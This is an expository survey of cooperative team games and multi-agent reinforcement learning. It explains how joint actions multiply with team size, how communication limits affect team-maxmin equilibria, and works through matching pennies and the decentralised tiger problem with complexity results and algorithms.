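# Team games with limited communication and the exponential growth of joint actions

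## Why a team's choices multiply, and what limited communication means

In a team game, several players receive the same payoff and therefore want the same outcome. They may face an opponent, as bridge partners do, or only an uncertain environment, as a group of search robots does. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), who build programs that learn together by trial and error, use "agents" and "policies" for what game theorists call "players" and "strategies."

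Team games are hard for two separate reasons. First, the payoff depends on the combination of the members' actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with every extra member. Second, the members see different things. A bridge player, for example, knows her own thirteen cards but not her partner's. If teammates could talk freely and in private, they could pool what they know and act as one player, but they would still have to choose among all the possible combinations.

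### Joint actions

A joint action consists of one action for each team member, chosen for the same moment. If two agents have 10 actions each, they have 100 joint actions, because each action of one can be paired with any action of the other. A third agent with 10 actions raises the count to 1,000. In general, the number of joint actions is the product of the number of actions each member has, so n members with m actions each have m^n joint actions. Five agents with 10 actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have 10 billion.

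Giving each agent fewer actions only delays the growth. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that figure to explain why plain Q-learning over joint actions is rarely practical. Q-learning estimates a value for every action in every state, so here it needs a separate estimate for each joint action in each state. *Distributed Equilibrium-Seeking in Target Coverage Games via Self-Configurable Networks under Limited Communication* (2026) describes ten sensors that can each point in four directions while an attacker tries to spoil their coverage. Together, the sensors have 4^10 joint actions, a little over a million.

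Having to explore joint actions can slow learning even with two agents. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents with six actions each to collect items on a small grid. A central learner had to explore 36 joint actions in every state, while two separate learners explored six actions each. Both methods learned the same optimal plan, but the separate learners did so sooner. In a similar task, going from three agents to five raises the number of joint actions from 216 to 7,776. The number of states also grows, because each new agent adds its own position. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that more agents make it harder to work out whose action earned a reward.

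The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents only if each new agent brings new decisions. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible settings. The plant has k^1000 combinations of settings whether one controller sets all the variables or a hundred controllers divide them up.

### Joint strategies

A strategy specifies an action for every situation the agent can tell apart. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations. This growth is separate from the growth in joint actions and occurs even with a single agent. An agent with m actions in each of s situations has m^s strategies. With two actions, ten situations allow 1,024 strategies and twenty allow about a million.

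The number of situations also grows when the agent remembers what it has seen. In *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) counts each possible history of observations as a separate situation. If an agent has two actions at every step and receives one of two observations after each step, it has one possible history at the first step, two at the second and four at the third. Over three steps, the agent must choose one of two actions for each of seven situations, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible plans. A fourth step raises the totals to 15 situations and 32,768 plans.

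A joint strategy assigns one strategy to each member, so these numbers multiply across the team. Two agents of this kind have four joint actions at each step and 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint strategies over three steps. A method that handles many joint actions may not help with long histories, and vice versa.

### The basic ideas of game theory in one small game

Rock-paper-scissors, played in turns, can introduce the rest of the vocabulary. Ana writes her choice on a slip of paper and lays it face down. Ben then names his choice. The loser gives the winner one point, and in a tie neither player gains or loses a point. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

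When Ben chooses, the game is in one of three positions, and he cannot tell which. Those three positions form an information set, which is a set of positions that the player about to move cannot distinguish. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a pure strategy as a choice of one action for each information set. Ben has one information set with three actions, so he has three pure strategies. If Ana laid the slip face up, he would have three information sets and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies, including one that always wins by beating whatever she wrote.

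Suppose the slip stays face down, but Ana knows that Ben plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns her a quarter of a point on average, rock earns nothing and scissors loses a quarter. Paper is therefore her best response, the strategy with the highest average score against a fixed strategy of the other side.

If Ana doesn't know Ben's habits, she can ask what she can guarantee. Any single choice guarantees only −1, because an opponent who foresaw it would beat it. A mixed strategy, which picks among pure strategies at random with set probabilities, does better. If she plays each option with probability 1/3, she averages 0 whatever Ben does. The best average a player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent is her maxmin value, which is 0 here.

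A computer can find such a strategy with a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, so no unknown multiplies another. Ana's unknowns are her probabilities r, p and s for rock, paper and scissors, and her guarantee v. Her average is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. Each average must be at least v, the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, and v should be as large as possible. The three averages add up to zero, so v cannot exceed 0, and she reaches 0 by playing each move with probability 1/3. Known algorithms solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size, which is why researchers studying team games so often try to turn a problem into one.

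In a finite two-player zero-sum game, Ana could announce her probabilities in advance without losing anything. This is not always true for a team. If two teammates randomise separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. The program is then no longer linear, because it contains products of unknowns.

### What a team facing an opponent may share

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) sorts teams by when their members can communicate: before and during play, only before play, or never.

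When team members can talk freely and privately during play, they report everything they see and receive coordinated instructions. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, notes that the team then effectively becomes a single player, and the standard methods for two-player zero-sum games apply directly.

A team that can only plan beforehand can still share randomness, a random signal that teammates see and the opponent does not. Farina imagines that the members meet in secret, write several complete plans, each with a strategy for every member, and seal them in envelopes. Just before play, they draw one envelope with agreed probabilities and follow its plan. They can make the draw without meeting by using a common clock to seed identical random number generators. The best result that a team can guarantee in this way is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor).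 Finding it is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. However, *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that efficient algorithms exist when the teammates' information differs only to a limited extent.

Without shared randomness, each member has to randomise alone, and the team's best guarantee is the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME). Celli and Gatti give the examples of guards from different security agencies who may not exchange information and units that must operate in stealth. Finding a TME is the hardest of the problems because the members' probabilities are multiplied together. Even finding a Nash equilibrium, a weaker goal in which no single player gains by changing strategy alone, is difficult. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026)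 reports that this can be done in polynomial time for two players. For a team against one adversary, and for two opposing teams, the problem is among the hardest in the classes CLS and PPAD, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

More communication never lowers the team's value, since the members can always ignore it, but how much it adds varies enormously. In one game constructed by Celli and Gatti, an opponent picks one of several actions and a "spy" on the team sees the choice. The team wins only if all the spy's teammates match it. With ten actions and three teammates besides the spy, a team that can talk freely wins every time. If the teammates have only shared randomness, they can guess together and win one game in ten, and if they guess separately, they win one in a thousand. Celli and Gatti built this game to be extreme. In randomly generated games, they found that the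 loss from poorer communication was extremely small.

### What free talk leaves in place

The effect of communication is easiest to see in teams without an opponent. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) describes the ideal case, in which every agent sends its observation to all the others at each step over a free, noiseless channel. The agents then all compute the same best joint action, and each carries out its own part. If every agent already sees the full state, they can do this without communicating.

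The two agents with 16,384 joint strategies show why pooling observations helps so much. A controller that hears both agents receives one of four joint observations after each step, so it has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations to plan for and 4^21 strategies, about 4.4 trillion. Its problem is still easier than the silent agents' because it can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best joint action separately for each record of past actions and observations. There are 273 such records with four joint actions each, so 1,092 evaluations are enough. The silent agents cannot plan this way, because what one should do after a given history depends on what the other would do after every history it might have had, and vice versa.

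Complexity theory supports this. With free communication, planning for a team is PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent with partial observations, according to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011). PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that without shared information the problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general.

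These results measure difficulty against the size of the problem's description, which lists the consequences of every joint action. As Spaan and colleagues point out, this description grows exponentially with the number of agents. For ten agents with ten actions each, it has at least ten billion entries per state. Free communication does not shorten it, so a team has to find structure in the payoffs instead, for example by building the value of a joint action from one smaller estimate per agent.

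### Between silence and free talk

Most real teams can communicate a little, and without a separate channel, their visible actions can carry signals. Carminati and colleagues give an example in which one teammate sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. Her partner and the opponent then both guess the random bit, and the team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. An honest announcement helps both listeners equally. But if the teammates have secretly flipped a coin beforehand, she can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Her partner can then decode the message while the opponent learns nothing, so the team wins half its games instead of a quarter.

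Other teams have a channel that is narrow, is unreliable or uses scarce resources. In the sensor network, limited bandwidth restricts how many teammates each sensor can receive information from. Albrecht and colleagues model a message as an extra part of an agent's action that teammates observe but that doesn't change the environment. Their model can include noise, lost messages and a limited range. Messages also multiply the number of joint actions. Three agents with six moves each have 6^3 = 216 joint actions, but if each can also send one of four messages with every move, each has 24 choices and the team has 24^3 = 13,824 joint actions.

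When each message carries a penalty, a team must decide when to communicate. In an example from Spaan and colleagues, two agents must meet at one of two places without knowing which is the right one, and each can accept a penalty to find out. If the penalty for a message is smaller than the penalty for enquiring, one agent can enquire and tell the other. If it is too large, both may do better to enquire for themselves. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) finds that planning when to communicate under such penalties is as hard as the general problem with no communication.

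A game may also limit the number of hints, or let teammates talk freely but only in public, where opponents can hear them. Each case in the table isolates one of these limits.

| Case | The limit it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two teammates at matching pennies | No talk, and a choice between separate and shared randomness |
| The two-agent tiger problem | No messages at all, with no opponent to complicate matters |
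| Two colluding poker players | A plan made beforehand, then only bets that the victim also sees |
| Liar's dice between two teams | Hidden information and public bids on both sides |
| Bridge | Bids that inform a partner and the opponents at once |
| Hanabi | A limited supply of hints |
| Prisoners and a light switch | A channel that holds one bit |
| Avalon | Open discussion with unidentified opponents in the group |
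| StarCraft battles | A separate controller and a partial view for each unit |
| Learning in a Markov game, where joint actions also change the state | Too many joint actions to try each one |

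## Two teammates against one opponent at matching pennies

Matching pennies is a one-shot game, in which every player acts once without seeing what the others have done. In the team version that Farina analyses, Cara and Dan play together against Otto. Each of the three turns a penny to heads or tails. If all three pennies match, the team scores 1 and Otto loses 1. Otherwise nobody scores. Cara and Dan have only four joint actions, so the number of combinations is not yet an obstacle. Their difficulty is matching each other without becoming predictable to Otto.

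### Shared and separate coin flips

If Cara and Dan share randomness, they can both copy a fair coin flip that Otto doesn't see. They then match his penny half the time, whatever he does. They cannot guarantee more, because if Otto also flips a fair coin, no joint action wins more than half the time.

When the teammates must randomise separately, Cara shows heads with probability x and Dan with probability y. The team averages xy if Otto shows heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) if he shows tails, and its guarantee is the smaller of these averages. If both teammates flip fair coins, both averages are 1/4.

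No other choice of x and y does better. The product of the two averages, xy(1 − x)(1 − y), equals x(1 − x) times y(1 − y). A probability multiplied by its complement is at most 1/4, so this product is at most 1/16, and the two averages cannot both exceed 1/4. The TME value is therefore 1/4, half of what shared randomness would guarantee. It is lower because two separate fair coins disagree half the time, and the team cannot win when they do.

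### Why it matters who commits first

The value of 1/4 is the maxmin value, which assumes that the team commits to its probabilities first and Otto responds. If Otto instead commits first, to showing heads with probability z, Cara and Dan can both show whichever side Otto is more likely to show, without randomizing. They then win with probability z or 1 − z, whichever is larger. Otto's best choice is z = 1/2, so the minmax value is 1/2.

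In a finite two-player zero-sum game, these two values are equal by the minmax theorem. Here they are 1/4 and 1/2, so the equality fails when the teammates randomise separately. With shared randomness it holds, and both values are 1/2.

The theorem fails because it relies on averaging strategies, and the team's set of joint behaviours is not convex, meaning that an average of its members may fall outside it. Cara and Dan can both show heads, or both show tails. The average of these two plans would put probability 1/2 on two heads and 1/2 on two tails, with no mismatches. Cara and Dan cannot produce this with separate coins, because if each sometimes shows heads and sometimes tails, some mismatches must occur. Averaging their individual probabilities instead gives two fair coins, which spread the probability evenly over all four joint actions.

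### The team's best equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller introduced the TME in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). They proved that every finite game between a team and one opponent has a TME, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff.

In matching pennies, the TME has all three players flipping fair coins. If Cara switches to always showing heads, she still matches both Dan and Otto a quarter of the time, so she gains nothing. Dan and Otto also gain nothing by switching alone. Cara and Dan could raise their score to 1/2 if they both switched to heads while Otto kept flipping his coin, but a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changes that one player makes alone.

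This weakness also allows a much worse equilibrium. Suppose Cara and Dan always show heads and Otto always shows tails. The team scores nothing, and neither teammate can change that alone, because the other would still show heads. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses a game of this kind to show that a team's worst Nash equilibrium can be worth 0 when its TME is worth 1/4.

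No Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff than the TME. In any Nash equilibrium, the opponent plays a best response to the team's strategy, so the team receives exactly what that strategy guarantees. The TME strategy has, by definition, the highest guarantee.

Proving that this strategy is part of an equilibrium takes more work. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a short proof similar to the original. The proof starts from the team's best strategy and sets up a side game in which each member may change strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. The team's payoff in this game is the sum of the results of these separate changes. This sum contains no products of the new probabilities, so the minmax theorem applies.

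Suppose that some set of changes raised the guaranteed sum. Each member could shift a small fraction ε of her probability towards her own change. The team's guarantee in the real game would rise by an amount proportional to ε, while the side effects of several members changing at once would be proportional only to ε². For a small enough ε, the team would gain, which contradicts the assumption that its strategy was the best. So no such changes exist, and the team's strategy forms an equilibrium with the opponent's optimal strategy in the side game.

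### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's value with shared randomness divided by its TME value. In matching pennies, it is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. They prove that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the price is at most m^(n−2), where m is the number of actions each player has and n is the number of players, including the opponent.

The team can lose that much by lacking shared randomness, as in matching pennies with m-faced coins. The team scores 1 if all n players show the same face. With shared randomness, the teammates pick one face at random and all show it, so they match the opponent one time in m. The opponent can keep them from doing better by also choosing at random.

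The argument for separate randomising is the same as with two faces. The probability that the whole team shows a given face is the product of the members' probabilities for it. We can multiply these team probabilities over all m faces and group the factors by teammate. Each teammate contributes m probabilities that add up to 1, and their product is largest when each equals 1/m. The overall product is therefore at most (1/m)^(m(n−1)), so for at least one face the team's probability is at most 1/m^(n−1), and the opponent chooses that face. If every member chooses uniformly, the team guarantees exactly 1/m^(n−1), and dividing 1/m by this value gives m^(n−2).

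| Faces | Teammates | Joint actions | Value with shared randomness | Value with separate randomness | Price of uncorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 1/10 | 1/10,000 | 1,000 |

To prove that the price of uncorrelation is never higher, Basilico and colleagues convert any correlated plan into separate strategies. The first teammate plays each action as often as she would under the plan. Every other teammate chooses uniformly among the actions the plan ever assigns to him.

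If the plan uses a joint action with probability p, the first teammate plays her part in it with probability at least p, and each of the other n − 2 teammates plays his with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore occurs with probability at least p/m^(n−2). This holds for every joint action in the plan, so the team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its value against any opponent. In two-faced pennies, the recipe returns two fair coins, which is exactly the TME. The recipe takes polynomial time, so it is also a quick way to approximate a TME.

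The proof requires nonnegative payoffs, since otherwise the extra joint actions produced by randomising separately could do harm. Zhang and An (2020), in *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games*, give an example with three actions per player. The team scores 1 if all three players match. It also scores 1/4 whenever Cara picks 1 and Dan picks 2, but loses 5/4 whenever Cara picks 2 and Dan picks 1. The best correlated plan is to match on a random number, so the recipe has both teammates choose uniformly. Their average is then (1 + 1/4 − 5/4)/9 = 0, although they could guarantee 1/4 if Cara played 1 and Dan played 2. Adding 5/4 to every payoff would remove the negative numbers but also change the ratio, since the recipe would earn 5/4 where at least 3/2 was possible.

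The price is usually far below its maximum. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and found an average price of about 1.15 for three players with many actions each. This average is slightly too high wherever their solver fell short of the true TME. Games with random payoffs seldom require teammates to match exactly, but other kinds of game do. In a model of firms that compete by setting prices, shared randomness seemed to become more valuable as the number of actions grew.

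### A large easy problem and a small hard one

With shared randomness, the team can treat each joint action as a single choice with its own probability. In matching pennies, this gives a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the four joint actions and the team's guaranteed payoff v. The team maximises v, subject to v being no more than either the probability of two heads or the probability of two tails.

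In general, the program has m^(n−1) unknown probabilities, one for each of the team's joint actions. Four teammates with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions. The table of payoffs that defines the game is even larger, with m^n entries, so solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the table.

A team without shared randomness has far fewer unknowns. The same four teammates need only 40 probabilities, ten each. But these probabilities are multiplied together, so a method that steadily improves the team's strategy may stop at one that is not the best.

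The team's best strategy and its value can both be irrational. Suppose that matching on tails pays 2 instead of 1, and that Cara and Dan each show heads with probability x. Their best choice of x makes Otto indifferent between heads and tails, so x² = 2(1 − x)². The solution is x = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and the team's value is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. With shared randomness, the team would show two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails otherwise, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008) devised this example in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, and Basilico and colleagues corrected a sign error in it.

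Hansen and colleagues also found that if two teammates face an opponent with only two actions, and every payoff is 0 or 1, the TME value is always 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. A computer can find it in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Matching pennies belongs to the 1/4 case, in which each teammate must separately guess which of the opponent's actions to beat. With a third payoff value or a third action for the opponent, the TME value can be irrational.

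Hansen and colleagues proved that, with only two teammates and payoffs of 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to approximate the TME value to within 1/m^c, for any fixed positive c. They strengthened a proof by Borgs and colleagues, which covered only much smaller errors, by copying every action many times. The copies don't change the value of the game, but they make m larger, so an error that was small relative to the old m is no longer small relative to the new one.

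Checking a proposed strategy is much easier than finding one, because the checker only has to try each of the opponent's actions. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) places the problem in NP for this reason, after rounding the probabilities to fractions. Carminati and colleagues likewise allow a tiny error when they classify such problems, because the exact probabilities may be irrational.

The problem is also easier when the opponent has few actions. If Otto has k actions, each teammate needs to mix at most k of their own. With Dan's strategy fixed, Cara faces Otto in a two-player zero-sum game, where by a classical theorem she needs no more than k actions. The same argument then applies to Dan with Cara's new strategy fixed. A computer can therefore try every set of k actions for each teammate, which takes polynomial time if k and the number of players are fixed.

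### Four ways to search for a TME

Basilico and colleagues compared several algorithms on 100 random games of each size, with a limit of one hour per game. Global optimisation, using a solver called BARON, gave the best strategies. BARON tracks the best guarantee it has found so far and an upper limit on what any strategy could guarantee. When the two are equal, it has found the TME.

BARON usually solved three-player games with up to 15 actions per player, but with four or five players it managed only five actions each. On larger games, the best strategy it found was still worth at least 70% of its upper limit, with up to 130 actions per player for three players, 45 for four and 20 for five. The three-player game with 130 actions each has more than two million outcomes. With 140 or 150 actions, the upper limit was too loose to be useful, and BARON ran out of memory on some of the other large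 games.

A second method, support enumeration, tries only simple strategies, in which each teammate picks at random from a list of actions that may include repeats. Hansen and colleagues use a known theorem to show that fairly short lists are enough. They fix one teammate's optimal strategy and replace the other's with a list, which introduces a small error, and then replace the first teammate's strategy in the same way. But the lists must grow with the logarithm of the number of actions. For any fixed length, Hansen and colleagues construct games in which an opponent can defeat every pair of lists of that length, even though teammates who spread their choices widely would almost always win.

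The running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, and the actual numbers are still unmanageable. With ten actions and an allowed error of 0.1, Basilico and colleagues use lists of 116 entries. Each teammate has about 15 trillion such lists, so there are more than 2^87 pairs to try.

| Actions per player | Allowed error | Pairs of lists to try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | more than 2^12 |
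| 5 | 0.1 | more than 2^41 |
| 10 | 0.5 | more than 2^21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | more than 2^87 |

Hansen and colleagues split the allowed error equally between the two replacements, which would make the lists four times as long. In the experiments, the method finished within the hour for games with more than 20 actions only when the allowed error was 1. All payoffs lay between 0 and 1, so an allowed error of 1 guarantees nothing about the result.

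A third method, iterated linear programming, changes one teammate's strategy at a time. If the other teammates' strategies are fixed, the remaining teammate faces the opponent in a two-player game, which a linear program can solve. The algorithm solves this program for each teammate, adopts the change that helps the team most, and repeats until no such change helps.

This can go wrong in matching pennies. Suppose Cara and Dan both start by showing heads 80% of the time. The program then switches one of them, say Cara, to 20%, and the team averages 0.16 whichever side Otto shows. Neither teammate can improve on this by changing alone, so the algorithm stops at 0.16, although 0.25 is possible. If Cara moved to 30% and Dan to 70% at the same time, they would guarantee 0.21.

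Basilico and colleagues therefore restarted the algorithm from many random strategies and kept the best result. It handled every game tested, including those too large for BARON, and with three players its strategies were almost as good as BARON's. The recipe for converting correlated plans also handled every game, but its strategies were worse, worth more than 80% of BARON's with three players and more than 60% with more players. Approximation generally became easier as the number of actions grew, perhaps because larger random games more often have a good strategy that uses few actions.

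Column generation avoids listing every action. It starts with a few actions for each player, finds an equilibrium of this small game, adds each player's best response from the full game, and repeats. In a two-player zero-sum game, this leads to the optimal strategy. Zhang and An prove that in a team game it leads to a Nash equilibrium, but this may not be the best one for the team.

The paper's example is matching pennies with different labels and a prize of 10. Suppose the small game starts with only heads for all three players. The team wins every time, so Otto adds tails. Cara and Dan now score nothing, but neither gains by adding tails unless the other does too, so the algorithm stops. The TME would have given them 2.5.

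Zhang and An fix this by also adding joint actions. Before it stops, their algorithm looks for a joint action outside the small game that would beat the current value against one of the opponent's listed actions. In pennies, it would find that two tails win 10 against Otto's tails and add that joint action. A faster version first solves the game with shared randomness and starts from the actions used in that solution.

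They tested the faster version on games in which two police officers each block one edge of a road network while an adversary travels to a target. On networks with 100 nodes it took 57 seconds on average, while a method that listed every path ran out of memory. Plain column generation obtained 26% to 56% less value for the team than the new algorithm, and the recipe obtained 38% to 87% less. These losses are much larger than in Basilico and colleagues' random games, so good results on random payoffs may not carry over to structured problems.

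### Settling for any Nash equilibrium

A team that cannot find its TME might accept any Nash equilibrium instead. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* proves that finding an approximate one is CLS-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class CLS (continuous local search). Problems in CLS always have a solution, and a local search that keeps improving some smooth quantity will eventually reach one, though it may take a very long time.

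In each round, the algorithm in the proof first finds the opponent's best response to the team's current strategy. Every teammate then shifts her probabilities slightly in the direction that would help most against this response. Finally, the algorithm solves a linear program to look for an opponent's strategy that would form an approximate equilibrium with the team's new strategy. If it finds one, it stops.

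Since all teammates move at once, this method would not get stuck at the point where Cara shows heads 20% of the time and Dan 80%. The number of rounds it needs is at most a polynomial in the size of the game divided by ε⁴, where ε is the most that any player could still gain by changing strategy alone. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this limit by 10,000. The algorithm is therefore efficient for moderate accuracy, but not when each extra digit of accuracy must add only a little to the running time. CLS-completeness concerns this stricter requirement.

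A Nash equilibrium is easier to find than a TME because the search can stop as soon as it passes a local test. In pennies, the bad equilibrium in which Cara and Dan play heads and Otto plays tails passes. If Cara and Dan each shift a small probability δ towards tails, they both match Otto with probability only δ², so at first the team's score hardly changes and the algorithm finds no direction that improves it. To find the TME, it would have to compare this equilibrium with distant alternatives. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a team can therefore find a Nash equilibrium to within an error of 1/m in polynomial time, although that equilibrium may be worth nothing to the team. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the TME value that accurately unless P = NP.

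The original proof of hardness needed many teammates. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that two teammates and one opponent are enough. Without an opponent, two teammates can just pick the largest entry in their payoff table, but finding an equilibrium in which both play the same strategy is CLS-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues add an opponent who can exploit any difference between the teammates, which forces them to play alike. They also construct a game of the same size whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so looking for any Nash equilibrium instead of the TME does not always avoid irrational probabilities.

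*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) extends the approximation method to several independent adversaries and reports the first experiments with algorithms of this family. Other researchers have extended the method to adversarial team Markov games, in which joint actions also change the state. The method cannot extend to all games between two teams unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* proves that this limit applies even to two teams of two players at moderate accuracy.

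## The two-agent tiger problem: cooperation without messages

In matching pennies, Cara and Dan had to coordinate without becoming predictable to Otto. Without an opponent, they would never need to randomise, but they could still fail to coordinate if they saw different things and could not talk. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced the standard example, the decentralised tiger problem.

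Cara and Dan stand in a corridor with two closed doors. A tiger waits behind one door and treasure lies behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, which gives the pair nine joint actions. They act simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice, and the team's reward depends on both their actions.

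| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and their errors are independent. If anyone opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again, and both teammates hear a meaningless sound that is equally likely to come from either side. The game continues until it reaches a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

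Neither teammate observes the rewards, so Cara cannot tell whether Dan has opened a door or even whether the tiger has attacked them. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, concede that it would be more natural to end the game when a door opens. The version in which play continues nevertheless became a standard test for planning algorithms.

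### The general model

The tiger problem is a small Dec-POMDP, or decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, define the model by listing:

- the agents, the possible states and the probability of starting in each state
- each agent's actions and possible observations
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action
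- the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state
- the reward for each joint action in each state
- the horizon

Here the states are the tiger's two positions and the observations are the two sounds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. A planner computes the joint policy in advance, using the whole model. During play, each agent follows its own part of the policy and knows only its own actions and observations.

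Researchers studied such problems before they had this name. The economists Jacob Marschak (1955) and Roy Radner (1962) founded team theory by studying people who share a goal but act on different information, at first in a single step. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that a second step can make the best solution more complicated. In his example, one controller sees a number and can shift it for a penalty, and a second controller must then guess the result from a noisy reading. With a single controller, the best rule for problems with these simple penalties and this kind of noise is linear. Witsenhausen's two controllers can do better with a nonlinear rule, because the first can use her shift to signal to the second.

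### What the best plan does

If Cara and Dan have only one step, they should listen, for a reward of −2. Opening the same door blindly would average −15.

Hearing one sound each still gives the agents too little evidence to open a door. If each then opened the door opposite the sound it heard, they would choose different doors about a quarter of the time, and their average reward for that step would be −12.2. With two steps, they should therefore listen twice and accept a total reward of −4.

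With three steps, the optimal plan is for each teammate to listen twice, then open a door if both sounds they heard came from the same side and listen again otherwise. At the last step, each teammate opens the treasure's door with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225 and listens otherwise. Weighting the rewards by these probabilities gives an average of 9.19 for the last step. After subtracting 4 for the first two rounds of listening, the plan is worth 5.19.

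Dan cannot see how convinced Cara is, so he needs enough evidence to trust both his own judgement and hers. This caution matters even more with four steps. If they listen three times and each opens a door only when all three sounds they heard agree, they average 4.80. If each followed the majority of the three sounds, they would choose different doors 11% of the time and average 0.05.

*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) confirms that the optimal values are 5.19 for three steps and 4.80 for four. The four-step game is worth less because the team cannot stop early. Listening a third time raises the average reward for the last step from 9.19 to 10.80, but the extra listening step subtracts 2 from the total.

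### Counting the joint policies

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy. A randomised policy's expected reward is an average of the expected rewards of deterministic ones, so it cannot exceed the best of them. An agent with a deterministic policy needs to remember only its observations, since it can work out its own past actions from them.

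Over h steps, each teammate can have 2^h − 1 different histories of sounds, with three possible actions for each history. In general, n agents, each with m actions and k observations, have m^(n(k^h − 1)/(k − 1)) deterministic joint policies.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
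| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 6 | 63 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

Each extra step squares the number of joint policies and multiplies the result by nine. Adding a teammate increases the number less. A third teammate with the same actions and sounds would raise the three-step total to about 10 billion, while a fourth step raises it to about 200 trillion.

Nair and colleagues evaluated every joint policy only for two and three steps. They also tried a search that needs less computation, which fixes one agent's policy, finds the other's best response and repeats until neither can improve. An efficient version of this search handled seven steps in 30 seconds.

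Like the matching pennies search that changed one teammate's strategy at a time, this search can stop at a poor policy. Nair and colleagues tested a variant with no penalty for jointly opening the right-hand door onto the tiger. Cara and Dan earn 20 on average if they both open that door at each of two steps without listening. But if Dan always listens, Cara does best to listen too, so the search can stop at a policy where both always listen, which earns −4. Restarting the search from other random policies can find the better plan.

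### What a message would be worth

Suppose Cara and Dan can tell each other what they hear, with no penalty for talking. After one round of listening, their sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and the tiger is then on the side they both heard with a probability of about 97%. They can then both open the other door. If the sounds disagree, they can listen again. Communication raises the value of the two-step game from −4 to 10.8 and the value of the three-step game from 5.19 to 13.0.

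If Cara and Dan can talk freely, they can also replace their whole history with one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, and plan like a single agent. Without messages, they share no such probability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a common belief.

Messages may also carry a penalty. In the two-step game, suppose each message subtracts p from the team's reward. If Cara always reports her first sound, both teammates can open the door away from it, and the team earns 7.5 − p. If Dan also reports his sound, the team earns 10.8 − 2p. Cara's message is worth sending if p is below 11.5, but adding Dan's is worthwhile only if p is below about 3.3.

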